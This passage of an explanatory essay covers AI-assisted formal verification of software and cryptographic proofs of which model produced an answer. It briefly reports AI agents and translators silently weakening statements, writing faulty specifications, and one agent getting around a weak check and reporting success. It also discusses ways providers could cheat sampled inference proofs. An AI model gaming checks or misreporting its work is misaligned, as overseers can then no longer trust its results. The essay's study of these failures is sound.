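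The harness is the weakest of these. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks. It should limit each read to the data that remains, but it mistakenly limits each read to the total size of the data. The harness reads only once, so the mistake does no harm there and the theorem is true. But if another program has 64 bytes of data and reads 40 bytes twice, only 24 bytes remain for the second read, and the library runs 16 bytes past the end. Reading in chunks is the normal way to use such a library, so its users could easily hit this bug after the library had been "verified".

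Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls to a library, and they have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the prover must reason about sequences of any length. Each harness also needs rules for which sequences are permitted. AI agents extracted these rules from each library's code and documentation, and the researchers checked the resulting harnesses by hand.

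*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes seL4 as about 8,700 lines of code with a proof that it does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. A theorem that rules out only crashes is weaker, because a library that never crashes but always returns the wrong answer would satisfy it. The comparison with seL4's twenty person-years is therefore a little generous to the new project. Even so, while trying to prove that the project's libraries had no bugs, Claude found some that people had missed in years of testing.

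### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs that the code behind the messaging app Signal protects conversations in several ways. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes private again after a theft, once the phones have agreed on fresh keys. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that opens a conversation.

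Cryptographers had already proved such properties for protocols on paper, but a programmer can implement a secure protocol badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect security guarantees of this kind to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs work at the level of machine instructions.

AlphaProof Code separates writing the specification from proving it. A person guides one AI agent as it writes the specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so these agents cannot make the proof easier by changing the specification.

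The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the figure at "over three million". The difference doesn't affect how far anyone should trust the result, because Lean's kernel checks those lines. People must still trust the kernel itself, which had bugs in 2026, and about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. They must also accept the usual assumptions about cryptography, such as that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

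The verification also covers only a test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). A fault in the app's screens or the phone's operating system could still expose a message.

Other groups report similar savings in labour. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The library's developers had reported that verifying it took three people five months. An AI system called CryptoProver built the new proof from a description of what the library's main functions should do and a fixed set of trusted mathematical facts. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, so it provides no guarantee for the faster versions that use special processor instructions.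 In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of Lean.

### Proofs need no review, but definitions do

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer and researcher Keles (2026) is optimistic about all this work but objects to how people describe it. Anyone can confirm a reported bug by running the program on the reported input. But a claim that a program is verified covers every possible input, and a mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the checker could invalidate it. People don't need to review the proof, but they do need to review these other parts, which is difficult.

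People used to handle this informally. Keles notes that when researchers announced a verified compiler or microkernel, others assumed the theorem was worth proving, because a trivial one would have damaged the researchers' reputations. Reviewers also examined the work and other teams built on it, but the work still turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of people able to review it has surely not grown nearly as much.

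Keles wants people to name the property they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". The history of seL4 shows why this is sensible. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, lists a proof of functional correctness for one family of processors, a later proof of integrity and, in August 2026, a proof that programs cannot learn information from each other without authorisation. Someone who heard in 2024 that seL4 was "verified" on those processors might have assumed that it already had all three.

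### Does it help to verify the compiled program?

One way to reduce the amount that needs review is to prove facts about the compiled program instead of its source code, as both Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. A proof about source code relies on the compiler to translate the program correctly, and compilers have many bugs. It also needs a model of the programming language, and each language needs its own. A proof about the compiled program needs only a model of the processor and operating system, and the same model works for programs in any language.

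This also helps against Thompson's tampered compiler, because the secret password it adds would be in the compiled program and the proof would have to cover it. The specification must still forbid such a password, since one that only rules out crashes would allow it.

Keles thinks the approach solves only a small part of the problem, since people must still trust large models of the processor and of Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, illustrates how much such a model has to cover. Anthropic's proofs are about RISC-V programs, but most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different and much more complicated version of the standard C library. A routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V programs and 316 in the x86 program that Leip's team studied.

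Leip's team at the security firm Zellic, working with V12, proved that one x86 program always ends in a specified way once it gets past its start-up code. They had to assume that the processor matches the one in their development machine, that Linux gives the program the memory it requests, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem doesn't rule out a crash during start-up.

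The compiler argument is good, but a proof about a compiled program applies only to that program. If someone compiles the same source code for a different processor, the result needs its own proof. Moving the proof to machine code also doesn't make the specification match what people want.

### When AI writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck in verification has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but most of the evidence they cite comes from other people's research.

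A formal model of software may not match the code it is meant to describe. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines and uses a published method called Raft to keep them in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI systems, the formal models they wrote scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

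AI systems also change statements while translating them into formal language. In one experiment, researchers gave a translator a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The translator restricted x to natural numbers without reporting the change. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim applied to no numbers and became provable, like the mistyped version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

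This kind of error is common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI-written specifications for programs accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. Having a second AI review the specification therefore helps, but it still misses many errors.

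Faulty specifications also let bugs into finished software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder was correct for only one of the settings it was meant to support. Another program passed every proof even though the steps that derive a secret key had a transposition error. In a third case, the agent got around a weak check and reported success.

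Some remedies take little effort. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the real program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. This can find places where they differ, but it can't prove that they always agree. A reviewer can also test a specification on programs known to be wrong. Trying the empty-list program on the first sorting specification would have revealed the problem at once.

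Other requirements have no good formal version. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, nikomatsakis (2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear "in a prominent fashion", and no formula defines prominence. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, which engineers can specify precisely, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose design depends on taste and comfort.

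For such cases, nikomatsakis has the AI agent write an evidence file, which records what the agent looked at and why it thinks the program meets the requirement. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that the recorded code hasn't changed since. If the code has changed, the agent must reassess whether it meets the requirement. The check can't assess whether the agent's reasons are good, so this is much weaker than a proof, but a person or a better AI can review the file later. It also takes less work, which matters when a proof would be more trouble than the mistake it prevents.

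### Decisions that come with proofs

Some decisions, such as those about tax, already have written rules that someone other than the AI's developer is responsible for. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI making such a decision return a proof with its answer. They call this *proof-carrying output*, which extends Necula's proof-carrying code from programs to individual answers.

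Suppose a tax authority charges 20% on income above £10,000, and a worker's signed pay statement shows £30,000. An AI calculates that the worker owes £4,000. Under the proposal, the decision would go through these steps:

1. The authority publishes its rule in a form precise enough for a computer to decide whether any given answer complies.
2. The worker supplies the inputs, as signed documents and answers to multiple-choice questions.
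3. The AI returns the answer with a proof that it follows from those inputs under the rule.
4. The worker, or an accountant acting for the worker, runs independent software that checks the proof.
5. Before acting on the answer, that person records a *commitment* on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds its maker to some data without revealing the data. Here the data includes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checking software.
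6. The person files the tax return, and reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

Step 5 creates a record that stops people from later misrepresenting what they checked or relied on, though it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. If the authority later questions the return, the accountant cannot produce a new proof and pretend to have checked it at the time, or deny having relied on the AI's answer. Avni and colleagues consider this record their main contribution to security, because neither an AI's answer nor a proof provides it alone.

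They built working versions for calculating tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle follows rules, and showing how a system arrived at a recommendation. They write rules about behaviour over time in a logic for statements about changing measurements, such as "the car stays at least two metres from the cyclist throughout the next ten seconds".

For a sum as simple as this worker's tax, ordinary tax software would work just as well. A proof is more useful when the answer is hard to find but easy to check, or when an auditor wants to know exactly which rule somebody applied. Generating the proofs may also be difficult. To help with this, Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on example cases and their proofs.

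They exclude three problems from the scheme, and each could easily affect the worker:

- **Free-form prose.** If the law allows "reasonable" expenses, a computer cannot decide whether a claim complies until somebody defines "reasonable" precisely.
- **Whether the inputs are authentic.** If the pay statement is a forgery, the AI can still give a valid proof that the tax follows from it.
- **Whether the specification is correct.** If the authority types £100,000 instead of £10,000, the AI can prove that the worker owes nothing.

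The scheme at least makes clear who is responsible for the specification. An authority that publishes its rules in this form can have lawyers and programmers check them once, and everyone can then use them. Most software has no comparable authority responsible for its specification.

### Proofs about AI in the physical world

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems that fly aircraft, run power grids or treat patients. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

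For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of a dangerous low in any year stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the controller meets this requirement in the model. The framework requires a quantitative guarantee, so nobody has to prove that an accident is impossible.

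Tegmark and Omohundro made a bolder case in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. Its subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that can do most of what people can). They want even the hardware to block any program that lacks the required proofs.

Proving things about a large neural network directly is much harder. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) suggests avoiding this problem by not putting the most powerful networks in charge of anything. People would instead ask a network to write what it has learned as an ordinary program, with a proof that the program meets a specification. Tegmark compares this to asking a brilliant scientist to write a new way to steer a rocket as code, then verifying the code, rather than putting the scientist in the cockpit. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn more of what they know into programs.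 But much of what people use AI for, such as conversation, may never fit into a program that anyone can specify.

The main objection, made in Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Programmers can model a processor well because engineers designed it to behave predictably. Proving that an AI will never help to make a dangerous new virus would require a model that predicts what a virus does to the human body, which wasn't designed to be predictable, and biologists are very far from having such a model. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical machine is harder to pass on than a proof about software, because the recipient has to check that the machine matches the model and keep inspecting it in case parts wear out or somebody tampers with them.

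Supporters can reply that a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their own uncertainty. The model of the patient could allow for a wide range of reactions to insulin, and the guarantee would then hold for any patient within that range. Engineers similarly certify a bridge for a maximum load without predicting every lorry that will cross it. Supporters can also restrict what the AI controls. An insulin pump that can release only so much insulin an hour is easier to reason about than one with no limit.

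These replies work fairly well for a pump or a bridge, where people have decades of measurements and know roughly what can go wrong. But people still need experiments to show that the range is wide enough, because no proof can establish it. Nobody has even a rough model of all the consequences of an AI that advises millions of people on anything they ask, so I think Dickson's objection stands in that case.

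Most of what researchers have built since is software. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. Tegmark reported in a November 2025 talk that AI systems could prove that an existing program met its specification in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When they also had to write the program, they succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 27% in Lean. His group was also working on Signal, which he said would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". The projects of autumn 2026 went well beyond those test cases, to compiled programs that people use.

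Progress on the physical side is harder to find. Avni and colleagues' autonomous-vehicle case comes close, since it checks a car's behaviour against rules about distance and time. But its proofs cover only the recorded measurements, so if a sensor overestimates the distance to a cyclist, the car can hit the cyclist and still have a valid proof that it kept two metres away.

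## Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer

A proof that a tax calculation follows the rules is valid whichever AI wrote it, but sometimes the user needs to know which model did. The hospital in the warfarin example would want to know that it got the large model it paid for. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker could tamper with a reply, and proposes *provable inference* to address both problems. *Inference* means running a trained model on an input to get an output, and provable inference adds a cryptographic proof that a particular set of weights produced that output.

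### From weights to proof

The process has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, like the accountant's commitment in the tax example.
2. The provider runs the model on the user's input and records the intermediate results.
3. Software turns the computation into equations that hold only if every step is correct.
4. The provider issues a proof that it knows weights and intermediate results that satisfy the equations, match the commitment and lead to the reply. The user checks this proof against the commitment, the input and the reply.

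The proof is usually a *zkSNARK*, a "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". According to *ArkLib*, a Lean project that formally verifies such systems, SNARK proofs are typically far smaller than the computation they cover and take much less computation to check than repeating it would. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum plans to use them so that its computers can check one proof instead of re-executing every transaction. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends the verifier a single message and needs no reply. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof can hide a model's weights, which matters to companies that want to keep them secret.

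An ordinary fingerprint of the weights would not be enough for this, because checking it requires a complete copy of the weights, which the user will never have. A common solution is to pass the weights through an error-correcting code first, so that changing even one weight changes a large share of the encoded data. The provider then combines fingerprints of the encoded pieces in a tree, as in proof of reserves. Later it reveals a few randomly chosen pieces, in masked form, to show that they agree with the weights in the proof. If the provider had used other weights, so many pieces would disagree that a few random checks would almost certainly reveal the switch.

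Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the computation, but not which chip did the work. A provider could answer the hospital with a cheap model and produce the proof afterwards. But this would work only if the large model gives the same reply, and the provider would have to run the large model to find out, so it would save nothing.

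### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result of a matrix multiplication with far less computation than the multiplication itself requires.

Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Each entry combines a row of A with a column of B, so the last one is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. A dishonest prover claims that it is 51. The verifier picks a short list of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

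- B times (1, 2) is (5 + 12, 7 + 16), or (17, 23).
- A times (17, 23) is (17 + 46, 51 + 92), or (63, 143).
- The claimed product times (1, 2) is (19 + 44, 43 + 102), or (63, 145).

The last two results should match, but they are 143 and 145, so the verifier rejects the claim without multiplying A by B.

For matrices this small, the test takes 12 multiplications, which is more than the 8 the ordinary method takes. For n × n matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications and the ordinary method takes n³. When n is 4,096, the test takes about 50 million multiplications and the ordinary method takes about 69 billion.

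The test always accepts a true product, but it can also accept a false one by chance. In this example, the verifier would miss the error if the second number in its list were 0. If the verifier draws each number independently and uniformly from s possible values, a false product passes with probability at most 1/s. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, that limit is one half, so the verifier would have to repeat the test many times. With a billion possible values, the limit is one in a billion after a single test.

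The list also has to be unpredictable. A prover who knew it would be (1, 2) could change the last row of the product to (45, 49), which passes because 45 + 98 = 143. The verifier must therefore choose the list after the prover has fixed its answer. In a non-interactive proof the verifier isn't there to choose, so the prover computes the "random" numbers from a cryptographic fingerprint of everything it has committed to so far. Cryptographers call this the Fiat–Shamir method.

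Fiat–Shamir lets a cheat retry in private, changing the commitment slightly each time until the numbers are favourable, so an error rate of one in a billion is much too high. Song's default settings allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, about 18 billion billion.

### Sumcheck and GKR

Freivalds' test still requires the verifier to read both matrices, and in a language model one of them holds the secret weights. The *sumcheck* protocol avoids this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value.

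The last entry in the example is a short sum, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The expression 3 + x equals 3 when x is 0 and 4 when x is 1, so it captures the row (3, 4). Similarly, 6 + 2x captures the column (6, 8). Multiplying them gives

(3 + x)(6 + 2x) = 18 + 12x + 2x².

This equals 18 when x is 0 and 32 when x is 1, which add up to 50.

The prover sends the expression 18 + 12x + 2x². The verifier checks that the expression's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random x, say 5, where the expression equals 128. The verifier then only has to check that the row's value at 5, which is 8, times the column's value at 5, which is 16, also equals 128.

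A prover who claims 51 has to send a different quadratic, such as 18 + 13x + 2x². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, but its value at 5 is 133, which reveals that the claim is false. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two values of x, so checking a value chosen at random from a large set almost always exposes the difference.

This saves nothing with two numbers but a great deal with long rows. Twelve binary digits are enough to label the positions in a row of 4,096 numbers. The protocol handles one digit per round, each time halving the number of terms in the sum. After twelve rounds, the verifier needs only one value derived from the row and one derived from the weights, and the provider can prove that the second matches the commitment. The verifier can check all entries of the product at once by combining them with random multipliers, as in Freivalds' test. For large matrices,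 the proof adds little to the provider's work of multiplying them.

A model has many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The GKR protocol, which Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008, works backwards through these layers from a claim about the final output. A sumcheck reduces this claim to one about a value derived from the layer before, and the process repeats until only claims about the original input and the weights remain. The user can check these against the input, which they know, and the commitment to the weights. The prover doesn't have to commit separately to the results in between.

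### Why rounding costs more than multiplying

These protocols are good at additions and multiplications, but a language model also rounds numbers, compares them and takes exponentials.

Suppose the model divides 1,000 by 256 and rounds down. The prover supplies the answer, 3, and the remainder, 232, and the verifier confirms that 3 × 256 + 232 = 1,000. A wrong answer of 2 with a remainder of 488 would also pass this check, so the prover must show that the remainder is less than 256. This is awkward because the protocols use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock, and "less than" is not a simple equation in that arithmetic. The prover can split the remainder into eight binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1, or prove that the remainder appears in a table of the 256 permitted values. Either method adds data for every number the model rounds.

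*Softmax*, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, needs exponentials, which provers often handle with tables too. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of a DeepSeek model rebuilt for SNARKs, which had to cover softmax, normalisation and other non-linear steps as well as matrix multiplication. In *Sable* (2026), also for language models, the components that handle individual operations commit to and check every row of data, whatever its values. Steps that take a chip almost no time can therefore account for much of the computation needed for a proof.

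Models also usually run in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation, so even the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Many systems avoid proving all this rounding by converting the model to whole numbers and proving the computation of that version instead.

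### What FlashProve does

FlashProve, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released on 2 November 2026, is the most prominent of these systems. Collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare helped build it, and anyone may use the code. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

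The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that Meta lets people download. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that many of its layers contain specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few at a time. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese-language account of the technical report, explains that each such layer picks one of 128 experts for each *token* (a word or part of a word) and also runs one expert shared by all tokens. About 17 billion weights are therefore active for any token. FlashProve proves the work only of the experts that ran, but it also has to prove that the model chose the right ones, because otherwise a provider could send every question through a useless expert. The proof hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture.

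Pogorelec (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider takes about 39 minutes to make a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the text. A user can check it without a GPU in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

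FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens a second counts every token in each request, including the prompt, so it is not the speed of proving newly written text. According to 孙's account, each proof in the main test checked only the first output token after the prompt, showing that the committed model gave that token the highest score. The team also tried checking every token in the reply, which made no measurable difference to the proving time. This makes sense because once the whole text exists, a model can process it in one pass and score the next token at every position. The speed was about 39.1 tokens a second if one counts only the reply tokens checked in this second test.

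Proving requests in batches also reduces the time per request. One request on its own takes about 58 seconds to prove, or 17.6 tokens a second. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, or about 9.3 seconds per request, because the requests share some of the work of checking the weights against the commitment. No single proof is ready that quickly, however. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 123 tokens a second for batches of 64, which the project's guide marks as unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

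FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes for *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its input. That ratio is for the batch of 24, and it rises to about 94 at the heaviest load tested. At the lower ratio, vLLM spends about 0.13 seconds of one chip's time reading a request that takes 9.3 seconds to prove. Writing a long reply one token at a time usually takes more chip time than reading the same text, so the overhead relative to the whole job would probably be smaller. The two programs also used different arithmetic, with FlashProve running a whole-number version of a model with 4-bit weights and vLLM running an 8-bit floating-point version.

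Even a much smaller overhead would be hard to justify for every chat message. Providers could generate proofs for only a random sample of requests, or rely on sealed hardware instead. Specialised chips may also reduce the overhead, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites several designs, including SZKP and LegoZK.

The prototype also has limits that extra chips would not remove. Its context can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which is enough for the question about warfarin but probably not for the patient's medical records. FlashProve confirms that a token had the highest score, but chat services often choose at random among likely tokens, so the check would reject an honest reply that included the second most likely word. To allow random choices, a proof must also show how the provider drew its random numbers. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could blame any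 odd word on chance.

FlashProve sends the reply first and proves it afterwards on separate hardware, so users don't have to wait. The hospital could therefore act on a tampered reply before discovering that it has no valid proof. A later check also can't recover a secret that an attacker has already smuggled out in a reply.

### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs in Lean. The proofs cover the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property.

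The release includes two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so users would normally run the other, written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but an attacker would look for one on which they disagree. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture similarly relied on faults that ordinary proofs had never triggered.

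The published paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs are three separate descriptions of the system. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise they match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper and the code, and the release includes an interactive visualiser to make this easier.

No part of the program that generates the proofs has been formally verified. This is a bigger concern for the provider than for the user, because a faulty prover could leak information about the weights but can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim. The user still has to trust the verifier and the computer it runs on, and to assume that nobody can break the cryptographic fingerprints the proofs depend on.

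### Is the proved model the one that runs?

If a provider serves a floating-point model but proves a whole-number version of it, the two can give different answers. Song argues that this is a more fundamental problem than cost. Small differences build up over long texts, and they matter most when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. The two versions may then choose different tokens, leaving an honest provider unable to produce a proof.

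Failed proofs can also leak secrets, because whether a proof fails depends on hidden values inside the model. Somebody who sends enough questions could learn about those values from the pattern of failures. A provider could avoid both problems by serving the whole-number version to its customers, but it would have to give up its usual software and arithmetic.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, is meant to prove what the provider actually runs. It is an independent project, not an Anthropic one. The provider commits to its number formats, hidden instructions and rounding rules along with the weights. While the model runs, the system records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation. The proof later checks a random sample of blocks to confirm that each one's recorded output is close enough to what its recorded input should give. Because each check starts from recorded values,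 rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next.

Because the proof checks only a sample of the computation, a provider at the default settings could skip just under half of the computation in each category, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Song chose these settings to catch cruder cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, which makes every block wrong. If at least half the blocks are wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is at most one in 2¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times is very unlikely to pass. Lowering that threshold from half to a tenth of the blocks raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

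Song also describes a trick that the system doesn't try to stop. A provider could set some of the model's internal values for the earlier text to zero partway through. In one example, this would skip about 70% of the work of processing a prompt while keeping the charged error far below the threshold. Song considers this cheat unlikely because its only purpose would be to fool the proof system, and hasn't measured how much it would damage the replies.

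### Other systems and their speeds

FlashProve has older and newer rivals. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for proving a language model's whole computation. According to its project page, the system works with GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2, and uses sumcheck and a form of GKR. A DeepProve proof goes as far as the choice of the highest-scoring next token, as does FlashProve's main test. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves a model layer by layer, and compares its results with those of two earlier systems, zkLLM and zkGPT. VerInf, an open-source system, produced a proof for Maverick before FlashProve did.

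A few published results show how little these systems' speeds have in common:

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Maverick, 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 58 seconds alone, or 223 seconds for 24 requests |
| VerInf | Maverick, 1,000 tokens | One DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve-Next | Sampled parts of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights | One RTX 6000D | 450 seconds |
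| *Sable* | One sequence of about 4,000 tokens | One GPU | 92 seconds, once set up |
| zkLLM | An attention step, 768 numbers wide | One A100 | Seconds |
| zkGPT | A similar step | 32 processor threads | Similar to zkLLM |

The VerInf comparison looks the fairest, because both systems proved the same model on texts of almost the same length. VerInf's proof was 93.6 gigabytes and took 17.7 hours to check, so FlashProve is a large improvement for the user. But an H100 is much faster than a DGX Spark, and 孙 notes that the proving tasks differed too, so these figures don't show how much of the speed-up in proving comes from better mathematics.

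*Sable*'s 92 seconds doesn't include committing to the weights or compiling the software's programs for the GPU. The software compiles them once per machine and type of chip, which is mostly why the first proof took 1,530 seconds. *Sable* also doesn't have a zero-knowledge mode yet, so its proofs may reveal something about the weights. Song lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for FlashProve-Next's newest version as unfinished.

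*NanoZK* takes its figures for zkLLM and zkGPT, which cover one small part of a model, directly from those systems' papers. Its own tests ran on a desktop processor and an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. The proving programs for the two earlier systems had not been released, so a fair test on the same hardware was not possible.

Ratios also need checking. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the numbers published around the launch of a related project, Attestable. One comment gave a ratio of 1,000, but the two figures just before it, 0.6 and 0.008, have a ratio of only 75. The paper's cost equations also give 75, although the separate costs noze recalculated differed from the published values by a factor of ten.

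A hospital choosing between these systems would learn more by running them all on the same model and chip, with the same arithmetic and text length. It should count only the reply tokens that each proof checks.

### True answers, safe models and audited models

As the warfarin example showed, proving which model produced an answer doesn't make the answer true. If the committed model wrongly tells the patient that ibuprofen is safe, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that advice. The proof may be useful afterwards, because the provider can't blame a hacker for the reply.

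Anthropic suggests that before releasing a software patch, a developer could prove that a named model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in it and found none. An H100 would take about two and a half hours to prove a million tokens at 110 tokens a second, or about seven hours at 39.1 tokens a second, the rate when only reply tokens are counted. This proof would have the same gap, because it would show customers that the search had happened but not that the patch was free of flaws. A developer who wanted a clean result could deliberately ask the model a poor question.

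A proof also does not show that the committed model is safe. A model trained to recommend a particular company's painkillers would produce proofs as valid as those of a model without that bias.

An audit can fill this gap only if the hospital knows that the audited model is the one producing its replies. Suppose an independent laboratory tests a medical model and publishes a favourable report, and the hospital then receives a valid proof with every reply. The hospital still doesn't know that the laboratory tested the same model, because the provider may have updated the weights since or given the laboratory a more careful version. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running. Participants thought this was technically feasible and commercially useful, partly because old test results may not apply to a modified model.

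For this to work, the laboratory has to record the commitment when it runs its tests and confirm that the commitment matches the weights being tested, for example by demanding a proof with each test reply. The hospital can then compare the commitment in the laboratory's report with the one it uses to check its own replies. The hospital shouldn't rely on the provider alone for the commitment, because the provider could give it a different one from the laboratory's.

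Matching commitments show only that the weights are the same. The same weights can behave differently when the provider adds hidden instructions to the prompt, so the laboratory should also record those instructions or use a system such as Song's that commits to them. If the laboratory tested the floating-point model but the commitment is to a whole-number version, the laboratory and the hospital have examined slightly different models.

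## Cheaper checks: re-running, sampling and sealed hardware

A hospital that wants to know which model answered its question could ask somebody it trusts to run the advertised model on the same question and compare the replies. This takes no more computation than the original request, and far less than a FlashProve proof. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so re-running works best for models that anyone can download. If the model is secret, the company would have to let an auditor run it.

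The comparison is complicated because the same model often gives different replies to the same question, even when it is set to pick the highest-scoring token every time.

### Why honest runs can differ

Double precision, the usual number format for scientific computing, keeps about 16 significant digits and can store 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 only approximately. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then adds 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.6.

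Language models usually run in formats with far fewer digits and add up thousands of numbers at a time, so small differences like this one sometimes change which token has the highest score. The reply then continues from a different token.

GPUs add numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that this happens mainly because batch sizes vary, not because different parts of the chip happen to finish first, as many people assume. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The hospital's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

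The lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The lab then replaced the GPU routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After that, all 1,000 replies were identical.

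### What identical replies cost

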